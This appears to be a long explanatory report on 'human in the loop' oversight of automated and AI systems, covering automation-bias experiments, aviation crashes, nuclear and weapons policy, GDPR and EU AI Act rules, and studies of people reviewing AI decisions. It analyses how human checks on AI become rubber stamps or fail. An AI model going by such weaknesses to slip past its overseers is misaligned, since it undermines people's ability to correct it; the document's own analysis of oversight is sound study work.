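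After full automation, people took longer to decide than those who had been working by hand. They had taken in the basic facts about as well but understood less of what the facts meant. People who had kept more control were less affected. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working something out to passively receiving it. If this explanation is right, telling supervisors to look harder at the screen won't help much, because they have already seen what is on it.

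A slower decision about a car journey does little harm, and the experiment can't show how much a delay would matter elsewhere. In an aircraft near the ground, it could be fatal. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, gave the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992 as an example of lost awareness. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a normal approach speed, that angle gives a descent of about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending roughly four times as fast as they intended. The display used similar figures for both settings, and Airbus later changed it.

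### Following a computer that is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice when the advice is wrong, or to miss a problem the system does not flag. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with a computer aid to people who performed it without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a matching experiment in detail.

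Eighty students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

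Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The wrong instructions led to more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 out of six, even though a correct instrument was on the same screen.

The students underestimated the computer, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. People can apparently know that a system is imperfect and still leave the checking to it.

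Yet the aid improved the overall score:

| Events | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

With the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the twelve where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless an error on one of those twelve did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on one of the others. This estimate is rough, partly because the experimenters counted any response as a success on the six events where the aid was silent. In their published summary, Skitka and colleagues stress that people without the aid did better, which was true when the aid failed but not over the whole session.

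Students working for course credit risk nothing if they miss a gauge, so the percentages may not carry over to a cockpit. The rule that the instruments are always right is also artificial, because real instruments can mislead, as a gauge did at Three Mile Island. But when Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

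### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measured airspeed. The computers received inconsistent speeds, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls suddenly had to fly by hand at night.

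The aircraft was still flying normally, and the speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. If he had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the flight would almost certainly have continued safely. Instead he overcorrected the aircraft's roll, so that it rocked from side to side, and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he held it up for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

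The automation made the pilot's job harder in two ways. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but without reliable speed readings this protection was off. The stall warning was also misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again, as if he had done the wrong thing.

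Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, calls the crash a dramatic example of skill erosion and writes that the pilots could not remember skills they had not used for years. This is probably only half right, because French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained in manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. They may have lacked the skill from the start. Bainbridge had foreseen this as well, noting that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills.

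The pilots noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, so complacency explains little here. They struggled to work out what was happening while several warnings sounded, and they had no time to build up the knowledge that Bainbridge's operators gathered before a shift. The two co-pilots did not resolve the problem together, although airlines had been teaching crew resource management for more than 25 years.

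A sudden handover is dangerous, but one crash is weak evidence of how pilots in general cope with it. The investigators examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their speed readings in the same way, and all the crews had kept control. A fair assessment of the automation also has to count the unreported flights on which it prevented an accident.

### Why flying became safer anyway

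Airliners became much more automated over these decades, and flying became much safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has calculated that the worldwide risk of dying per passenger boarding fell about 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968 to 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper on how people interact with automated systems, credits automated aids with a significant part in aviation's safety.

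These figures don't directly show how much automation contributed, because engines, radar, weather forecasts, air traffic control and crew training also improved in the same period. The ground proximity warning system is the clearest success, because it addressed one type of accident that became much rarer. The airline whose A320 crashed near Strasbourg had not fitted one.

The safety record is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, because she never claimed that automation makes systems more dangerous overall. Skitka's table shows how an aid can prevent many ordinary errors while making people worse at the few cases it gets wrong. The record does count against Wiener and Curry's suspicion that cockpits already had too much automation by 1980.

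Some of the studies Bainbridge cites also favour automation. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots reported planning further ahead with an autopilot when the aircraft had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think, but planning less when conditions outside were abnormal.

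Skitka tested training in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions or printing the word "Verify" beside each one. When the experimenters explained automation bias itself, students followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many silent events. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training cannot prevent automation bias, although it did reduce one form of it here.

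The result for pairs gives little reason to expect that a second reviewer will catch what the first one misses. However, the experiment did not test crew resource management, because the second student in each pair spent part of the time on multiplication problems and neither student had practised working as a crew.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating people's variability mainly as a liability to control. Training, procedures and automation all depend on people who adapt when the plan doesn't fit the situation. Birmingham and Taylor, by contrast, wanted machines that needed as little of this adaptability as possible. Wiener later argued that designers should reconsider the old advice to make people monitors and bring them back into a more active role, with computers supporting their decisions.

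The effect of giving people back some of the work depends on which part they get. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, reports an experiment in which 30 people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Letting the computer carry out the chosen actions helped most while everything worked, but people who no longer carried them out themselves recovered worse when the automation failed. Performance was also worse when the person and the computer drew up the options together than when either did so alone.

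## From engineering term to rule for weapons, data and AI

While aviation researchers were learning how easily people miss an automatic system's failures, the phrase "human in the loop" was spreading beyond engineering. Armed forces used it to promise that a machine would not decide alone to kill. Computer scientists used it for people who train a program by labelling data and correcting its output. European lawmakers wrote a similar idea into data protection law, which gave people a right to have a person review a computer's decision about them. AI policy now draws on all of these, although they give the person very different jobs.

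### Petrov and the promises about nuclear launch

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellite system had apparently misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

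Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. Petrov is their best case because he had information that didn't come from the faulty system, as Gordon Cooper did when he lined up his capsule by the stars. Petrov explained that he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted a system that was still new, and that the ground radars had picked up nothing.

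American commanders had similar false alarms before Petrov did. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack. Both times, officers checked other sensors and dismissed the warning.

But Petrov could only report an attack, and nobody knows whether the people above him would have launched missiles if he had reported one. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that it was lucky he was on shift that night. If he was right, it mattered which person was in the loop, and a rule that requires a human can't guarantee the right one.

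The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop. A 2024 White House version of this promise, quoted in *The End of the Loop* by the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. That same year, the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

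The word "informing" makes the American promise much broader than the joint statement. Petrov's role was to inform a decision that somebody else would have made. A country that replaced officers like Petrov with software could still honour the joint statement, as long as a person gave the final order.

Keating's main example is an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after an analyst using AI wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but nobody has reported how the analyst used the AI or who caught the mistake. If a sceptical officer caught it, the episode also supports having people in the loop.

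### What Directive 3000.09 requires

For other weapons, the American rule is looser than officials have sometimes suggested. In 2021 a colonel working on defences against small drones told reporters that the military lacked the authority "to have a human out of the loop". But DiNapoli notes that the loop appears nowhere in Department of Defense policy.

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012 and was last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that also appears in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012).

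The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, therefore calls the supposed requirement for a human in the loop a myth. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on.

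The Army's C-RAM gun shows why the drafters might have wanted this flexibility. It detects incoming rockets and mortar shells and fires hundreds of rounds at them. A person normally authorises the shot, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as reaching the limits of human reaction. The gun can also run fully automatically. The "appropriate" level of human judgement could reasonably be far lower for shooting down a shell about to hit a base than for bombing a house.

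The directive's weakness is that it doesn't say which is which. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed an opportunity to clear up the original's ambiguities. The directive is clearer about procedure. The Congressional Research Service explains that three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before it enters service, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Much of the required human judgement therefore comes years before anyone fires the weapon.

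The directive also leaves out software that isn't part of a weapon. Israel's Gospel system, for instance, analyses intelligence and recommends targets to human analysts. DiNapoli points out that an American equivalent would fall outside Directive 3000.09 unless someone built it into a weapon.

This gap matters because a recommendation can be decisive even when a person has the final say. Keating cites reports by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for another system, Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. In 2026, members of the US House of Representatives proposed a plan to close this gap by making the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

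### People who train the model

In machine learning, the "loop" is usually a cycle of training. For example, a person labels thousands of photographs as "cat" or "dog", a program learns from the labels, and the person corrects the program's mistakes. To save effort, the program can select the photographs it classifies with the least confidence, so that the person labels only those.

A later method replaced labels with choices. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second program learned to give each clip a score that predicted their choices:

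chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. When people's choices differ from the predictions, training adjusts the scores. The robot's program then practises whatever earns a high score. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. AI companies later trained chatbots in much the same way.

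A person who helps train a model is part of a feedback loop, because she sees what the system does and her response changes what it does next. Her job is more like the wartime gunner's than that of an official who approves decisions. But she may finish it months before anyone uses the system. A bank could truthfully say that its lending model had humans in the loop during training, even if nobody reviews the loans it refuses.

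### GDPR Article 22 and the right to a human

Data protection law focuses on the person affected by an automated decision. A French law of 1978 barred officials and companies from judging someone's conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile. The European Community adopted a broader version in 1995, and the current version is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018.

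Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least provide "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller" (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data). The person can also put their side and contest the decision.

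Suppose an online lender automatically refuses a loan and relies on the contract exception. The applicant can ask for an employee to reconsider. That employee was not in the loop when the computer refused the loan, and won't look at the case unless the applicant asks. This is closer to an appeal than to the approval step in Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Because of the word "solely", Article 22 may not apply if a clerk makes the final decision with the help of a score, so a lender could try to avoid the rule by having the clerk click "confirm". To prevent this, European regulators' guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws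 strongly on it, so the rule can apply even when an employee makes the final decision.

### How the EU's experts redefined the terms

In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which used the engineers' vocabulary but changed what it meant:

| Term | Usual engineering meaning | The expert group's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person steers the system or approves its actions | A person is able to intervene in every decision cycle |
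| Human on the loop | A person watches the system run and can step in | A person can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation |
| Human in command | No settled meaning | A person oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decides when and how to use it |

Under the first definition, a loan officer who never intervenes can still be in the loop. The group also expanded "on the loop" to include design, which happens before there is a system to monitor. "In command" added the choice not to use the system at all, which neither older term covered.

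The experts thought that having a human in the loop, intervening in every decision cycle, was in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Companies and officials tend to leave out this qualification when they offer the phrase "human in the loop" as an assurance.

### EU AI Act Article 14

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "human oversight" rather than using any of the three terms. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use.

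The article also requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, halt the system with a stop button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Skitka's experiment partly supports the last requirement, since explaining automation bias to students reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

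Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a hiring tool, the developer has to build in a way to override the ranking, and the employer has to assign a recruiter who is fit to use it. Neither article requires the recruiter to examine every ranking. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exemptions for some police and border work.

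Article 14 relies more on system design and less on individual complaints than the GDPR does. An applicant doesn't have to ask for a human overseer, because one should already be in place. But a recruiter with 300 applications to clear in a morning can make little use of the right to override, and the Act sets no minimum time per case. The American nuclear standard of 1984 set minimum times for operators to respond, so such a rule is possible, at least for well-defined tasks.

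Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

### American laws, from simple review to worker-in-command

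The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 14, and state legislatures have been writing rules for one sector at a time. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, divides their human-in-the-loop provisions, along with some federal ones, into four types:

| Type | Example | What it asks for | Status on 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Virginia HB 1642 | Some human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions | Law, passed in 2025 |
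| Worker-in-command | Federal Right to Override Act | Health workers may override a program's output in the patient's interest | Bill, from 2025 |
| More weight for the worker's evaluation | California SB 947 | A manager must gather independent evidence before acting on an algorithm's recommendation about a worker | Bill, from 2026 |
| Protected tasks | Texas SB 815 | No algorithms in denying healthcare benefits | Law, passed in 2025 |

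The Virginia law is the easiest to satisfy, because "involvement" could mean a careful review or a glance. Khan warns that even a cursory check can become a way to avoid a legal requirement. Some bills excuse a business from revealing that it used AI on a document, such as a medical one, if any person has reviewed it.

Workers who have the right to override an AI system may still hesitate to use it. A nurse may hesitate, for example, if her manager counts how often she disagrees with the software. An earlier version of another California bill, SB 1011 on critical infrastructure, would have banned systems and performance targets that might pressure workers into accepting a model's recommendations. Its sponsors dropped that ban but kept the right to override. A third California bill, AB 2575, would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. It responds to what Madeleine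 Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

California's SB 947 comes closest to giving the reviewer what Petrov had, because it requires her to look for evidence outside the system. A manager who has to compile her own file on each worker saves much less time by using the algorithm, so employers have a reason to resist the rule or comply only superficially. Texas avoids the problem of weak review by keeping algorithms out of the decision altogether.

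Legislatures have still enacted some of the stricter types. The Texas ban is law, and in 2026 Washington passed a law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision to deny a healthcare benefit. Passing such a law does not show whether the reviewers catch errors.

### The military position in late 2026

American weapons policy has moved towards faster deployment. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

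That autumn, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI. By 2 December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The AI supplier Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon "full, unrestricted access" to its models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but said that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. This objection would weaken as the systems became more reliable. A Senate committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version left more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association judged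 in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the rules faced an uncertain path through the full Congress.

Weapons with nobody in the loop are already in use. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) describes a Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine on 6 July 2026. The drones were beyond their operators' control and used AI to find fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, although he says the civilians were not the target.

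Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television on 20 November that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But he also said that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should start without a human involved.

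These are very different promises. A general who orders an offensive and releases 500 drones that choose their own targets would keep the narrower one, because a human launched the major operation, but break the broader one, because the drones make the decisions that follow. The broader promise would also seem to rule out running a C-RAM fully automatically.

China's own account was vaguer. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports it as a call to keep AI "always under human control". The agreement that Bessent described is so far a statement of intent that nobody could verify. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

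### DiNapoli's case for dropping the loop

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop. He argues that people can't agree where the loop is. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is in the loop if the loop includes steering, and on the loop if it covers only speed. The same problem arises with a fighter pilot who gives general orders to uncrewed aircraft flying alongside.

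His more serious complaint is that the phrase sets no minimum standard. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is in the loop, even if she does not know what she is firing at. Time pressure could push people towards this kind of automatic approval. An article in the Army War College's War Room (2026) calls the US military's assumptions about how people will work with AI unrealistic. It predicts that people who slow down a fast system will approve decisions in batches, defer too much to the AI or change its settings without permission.

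The idea of a human in the loop also draws attention to the operator and away from the designers. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, and later charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The system was in a mode that let sailors at one station take over the steering without the agreement of those at another. Control shifted by accident, and the crew were confused about who was steering. As with the light at Three Mile Island, improving the display might have helped more than improving the operator.

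DiNapoli's last objection is that the loop metaphor describes people by their position relative to a machine, when war is a human activity. This seems weaker than the other objections, because a rule can be good even if its metaphor is clumsy.

### Meaningful human control

DiNapoli would replace the loop with *meaningful human control*, a standard based on whether people can actually direct a system and answer for it. He traces the term to a paper that Article 36, a British campaign group, wrote for a 2014 meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. States have never agreed on a definition, and the organisations that have proposed one disagree about what such control requires.

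The International Committee for Robot Arms Control set the strictest test in 2014. It requires a commander to know the situation in the target area, have time to think about the target and the likely harm, and have a quick way to call off the attack. Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross also require that someone be able to intervene. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, does not require this, but asks for informed decisions, a tested weapon and trained operators.

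DiNapoli sides with the think tank on this point, because at least 30 countries already use defensive weapons that may act too fast for anyone to intervene. He proposes that control is generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can do this while designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and less control at one stage calls for more at another. For example, the supervisor of a drone swarm can't check every drone, but she can correct the swarm when she sees some going wrong.

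The approach rightly makes designers responsible, but it has a version of the fault that DiNapoli finds in the loop. He doesn't say how much understanding is enough, or how much testing makes up for having nobody watching. He considers this vagueness a strength and compares it to the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law. But courts have worked out what that standard means over many thousands of published cases, whereas armies choose targets in secret and few of their decisions come before a judge.

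He also argues that the United States already applies meaningful human control in practice, although its diplomats reject the term. If so, adopting the term would change little for weapons. The main gain would be in target selection, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

### Maoz's objection and the school at Minab

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) argues in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War Is an Illusion* that people in the loop are "effectively flying blind" because nobody really understands the inner workings of AI. He sees an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what the people using it want. For example, an AI might propose bombing a bridge at noon because the explosion will also block an ambulance route and delay the enemy's recovery. An officer who sees only the target, the time and a 90% chance of success may approve a plan she would have refused had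 she known the reason.

This objection is more fundamental than the complaint about red buttons, because more time and better training would not help her if the machine's reason remains hidden. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title. Petrov could doubt the alarm without knowing why the computer had raised it. A person can often judge a proposal by its likely effects, such as those on whatever stands beside the bridge, without knowing how a machine arrived at it.

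*Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz, describes the American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war as close to the scenario Maoz had warned about. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary military investigation blamed outdated intelligence that did not show that the building had long been used as a school. American forces used AI to process intelligence during the campaign, but its role in this strike is still in question.

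If the investigation is right, the strike is a poor example of an intention gap, because a system that followed its commanders' intentions exactly would have made the same mistake with the same data. Publicly available satellite images showed a sports field beside the building, so a person with time to look might have caught the error. Keating reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets that day. A single team working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each. The military must have had many teams and prepared many targets in advance, but at that pace a final check can easily become a formality.

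### The case for keeping a person

Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, goes further than DiNapoli in *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026). He argues that an illusion of oversight is worse than none because it creates "confidence without control". That is true if commanders take risks they would otherwise avoid. It is a good reason to stop advertising a weak check, but not for armies to remove the person, since even an inattentive reviewer may occasionally stop a disaster.

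In a 2022 article for War on the Rocks, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic accepts that human control can take many forms, but says a system will sometimes work less well with a person in the loop than without one. The value of having a person in the loop should therefore be tested for each task.

Supporters of human control also make a moral argument that would still apply if machines improved. DiNapoli imagines an autonomous drone following enemy fighters through a city. It fires when the expected civilian deaths are low enough to be lawful, although one block later there would have been none. A person might have waited. But programmers could make the drone wait too, and a tired or angry soldier might fire sooner. Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger's defence of human judgement, acknowledges human error in its title, *We Shot the Wrong People*. The part of DiNapoli's argument that still holds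 is that somebody should recognise the people on the other side as human and answer for killing them.

For a practical rule, the harm done by each of the two kinds of error probably matters more than the name of the standard. Requiring approval blocks an action whenever the person refuses or fails to respond. This is almost always the safer default for nuclear weapons, because an unnecessary launch would be catastrophic. Petrov's case is therefore a good argument for requiring approval of a launch. But when a mortar shell is falling towards a crowded base, waiting for an answer could kill the people the gun was built to protect.

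## What experiments show about people checking AI decisions

The value of requiring a person to approve each decision depends on how well people review. Researchers have tested this in courts, clinics and online experiments, mostly with single decisions such as a diagnosis or a bail ruling. Their results seem contradictory unless one separates three questions: whether the person catches the system's errors, whether she changes right answers to wrong ones, and whether the two together do better than the better of them alone.

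### How a competent reviewer can add errors

An invented example shows why the questions need separate answers. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide 1,000 claims, and the system gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who examines every claim corrects 8 of the 20 errors but wrongly overturns 29 of the 980 correct decisions, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 41.

She isn't especially careless. She overturned 40% of the wrong decisions and only 3% of the right ones, so she can tell them apart to some extent. But the right decisions outnumber the wrong ones by 49 to 1. Review reduces the number of errors only if

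share of wrong decisions corrected × number wrong > share of right decisions overturned × number right

She would therefore have to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, but she is only about 14 times as likely.

| Invented case | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original reviewer | 8 | 29 | 20 | 41 |
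| She catches every error | 20 | 29 | 20 | 29 |
| She overturns only 5 right decisions | 8 | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| The system is worse, but she is equally good | 80 | 24 | 200 | 144 |

Even if the reviewer caught every error, she would leave more mistakes than the system made. But with a system that gets 200 claims wrong, she would prevent 56 errors. Improving the system can therefore turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one, even if her skill stays the same.

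Counting errors treats them as equally bad, which they seldom are. If the 8 corrections restored rent money to families and the 29 mistakes delayed small payments by a week, the review was probably worthwhile. The review does more good than harm if correcting an error matters more than about 3.6 times as much as introducing one (29 ÷ 8).

Suppose a reviewer would get 100 claims wrong working alone, an AI system would get 20 of the same claims wrong, and the reviewer using the system gets 41 wrong. Together they make fewer than half as many errors as the reviewer alone, but about twice as many as the system alone. Much of the disagreement about human review comes from citing only one of these comparisons.

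### Predicting who will break bail

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) made both comparisons. American courts often use a computed risk score to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Green and Chen used machine learning to build such a score from the records of released defendants, so they knew who had later missed court or been arrested again. They then paid 554 online workers to each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimate their risk in steps of 10%. Some workers also saw the score.

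Each estimate earned points by the formula

points = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. An estimate of 20% earns 0.96 points for a defendant who behaves and 0.36 for one who doesn't. People averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, while the score alone earned 0.807. The advice helped them, but they would have done better still by copying it.

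Participants could not tell when to depart from the score. Their opinion of its accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw, and the more confident participants performed slightly worse. They gave estimates above the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. Part of the reason seems to be that they raised their estimates for people with many previous convictions, which the score had already taken into account.

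The participants were online workers rather than judges, and the profiles may have held too little information for any reviewer to add much. In a larger experiment later in 2019, which Green and Chen describe in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, participants who saw a similar score averaged 0.774 on bail cases. Somebody who ignored every profile and answered "30%" each time would have done slightly better, averaging about 0.781, because about 32% of those defendants broke the terms of release.

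### What hundreds of experiments have in common

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

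That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One group of researchers had used the same design for several tasks, and two of them show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
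| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. In the bird task, if the person's errors and the AI's were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 5% of pictures (0.19 × 0.27), so someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would reach 95%. The participants came close. On hotel reviews, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 88%, but participants were less accurate than the AI alone.

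Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the figures. The pattern across 420 papers was nearly the same: people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. It isn't clear that the shortfall has grown, because the margins of error overlap and the 0.35 is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results. The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the AI models were probably well behind those of late 2026.

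The best objection to this discouraging average is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI fails. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. They found that the typical experiment consisted of a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right.

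Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. When participants also saw explanations of the AI's advice, the person and the AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone by about 0.3. When participants saw explanations but never learned the answers, the pair fell short by about 0.31. The gain could easily be due to chance, since its range of plausible values included zero, and no experiment randomly varied whether participants got feedback. Berger and colleagues give a good reason not to apply the average to experienced reviewers, but they do not show that experienced reviewers do well. Many reviewers also never get such feedback. A recruiter, for example, rarely finds out how the applicants she rejected would have performed.

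### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people catch an AI's plausible errors. The 1,372 participants answered questions from an established reasoning test in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

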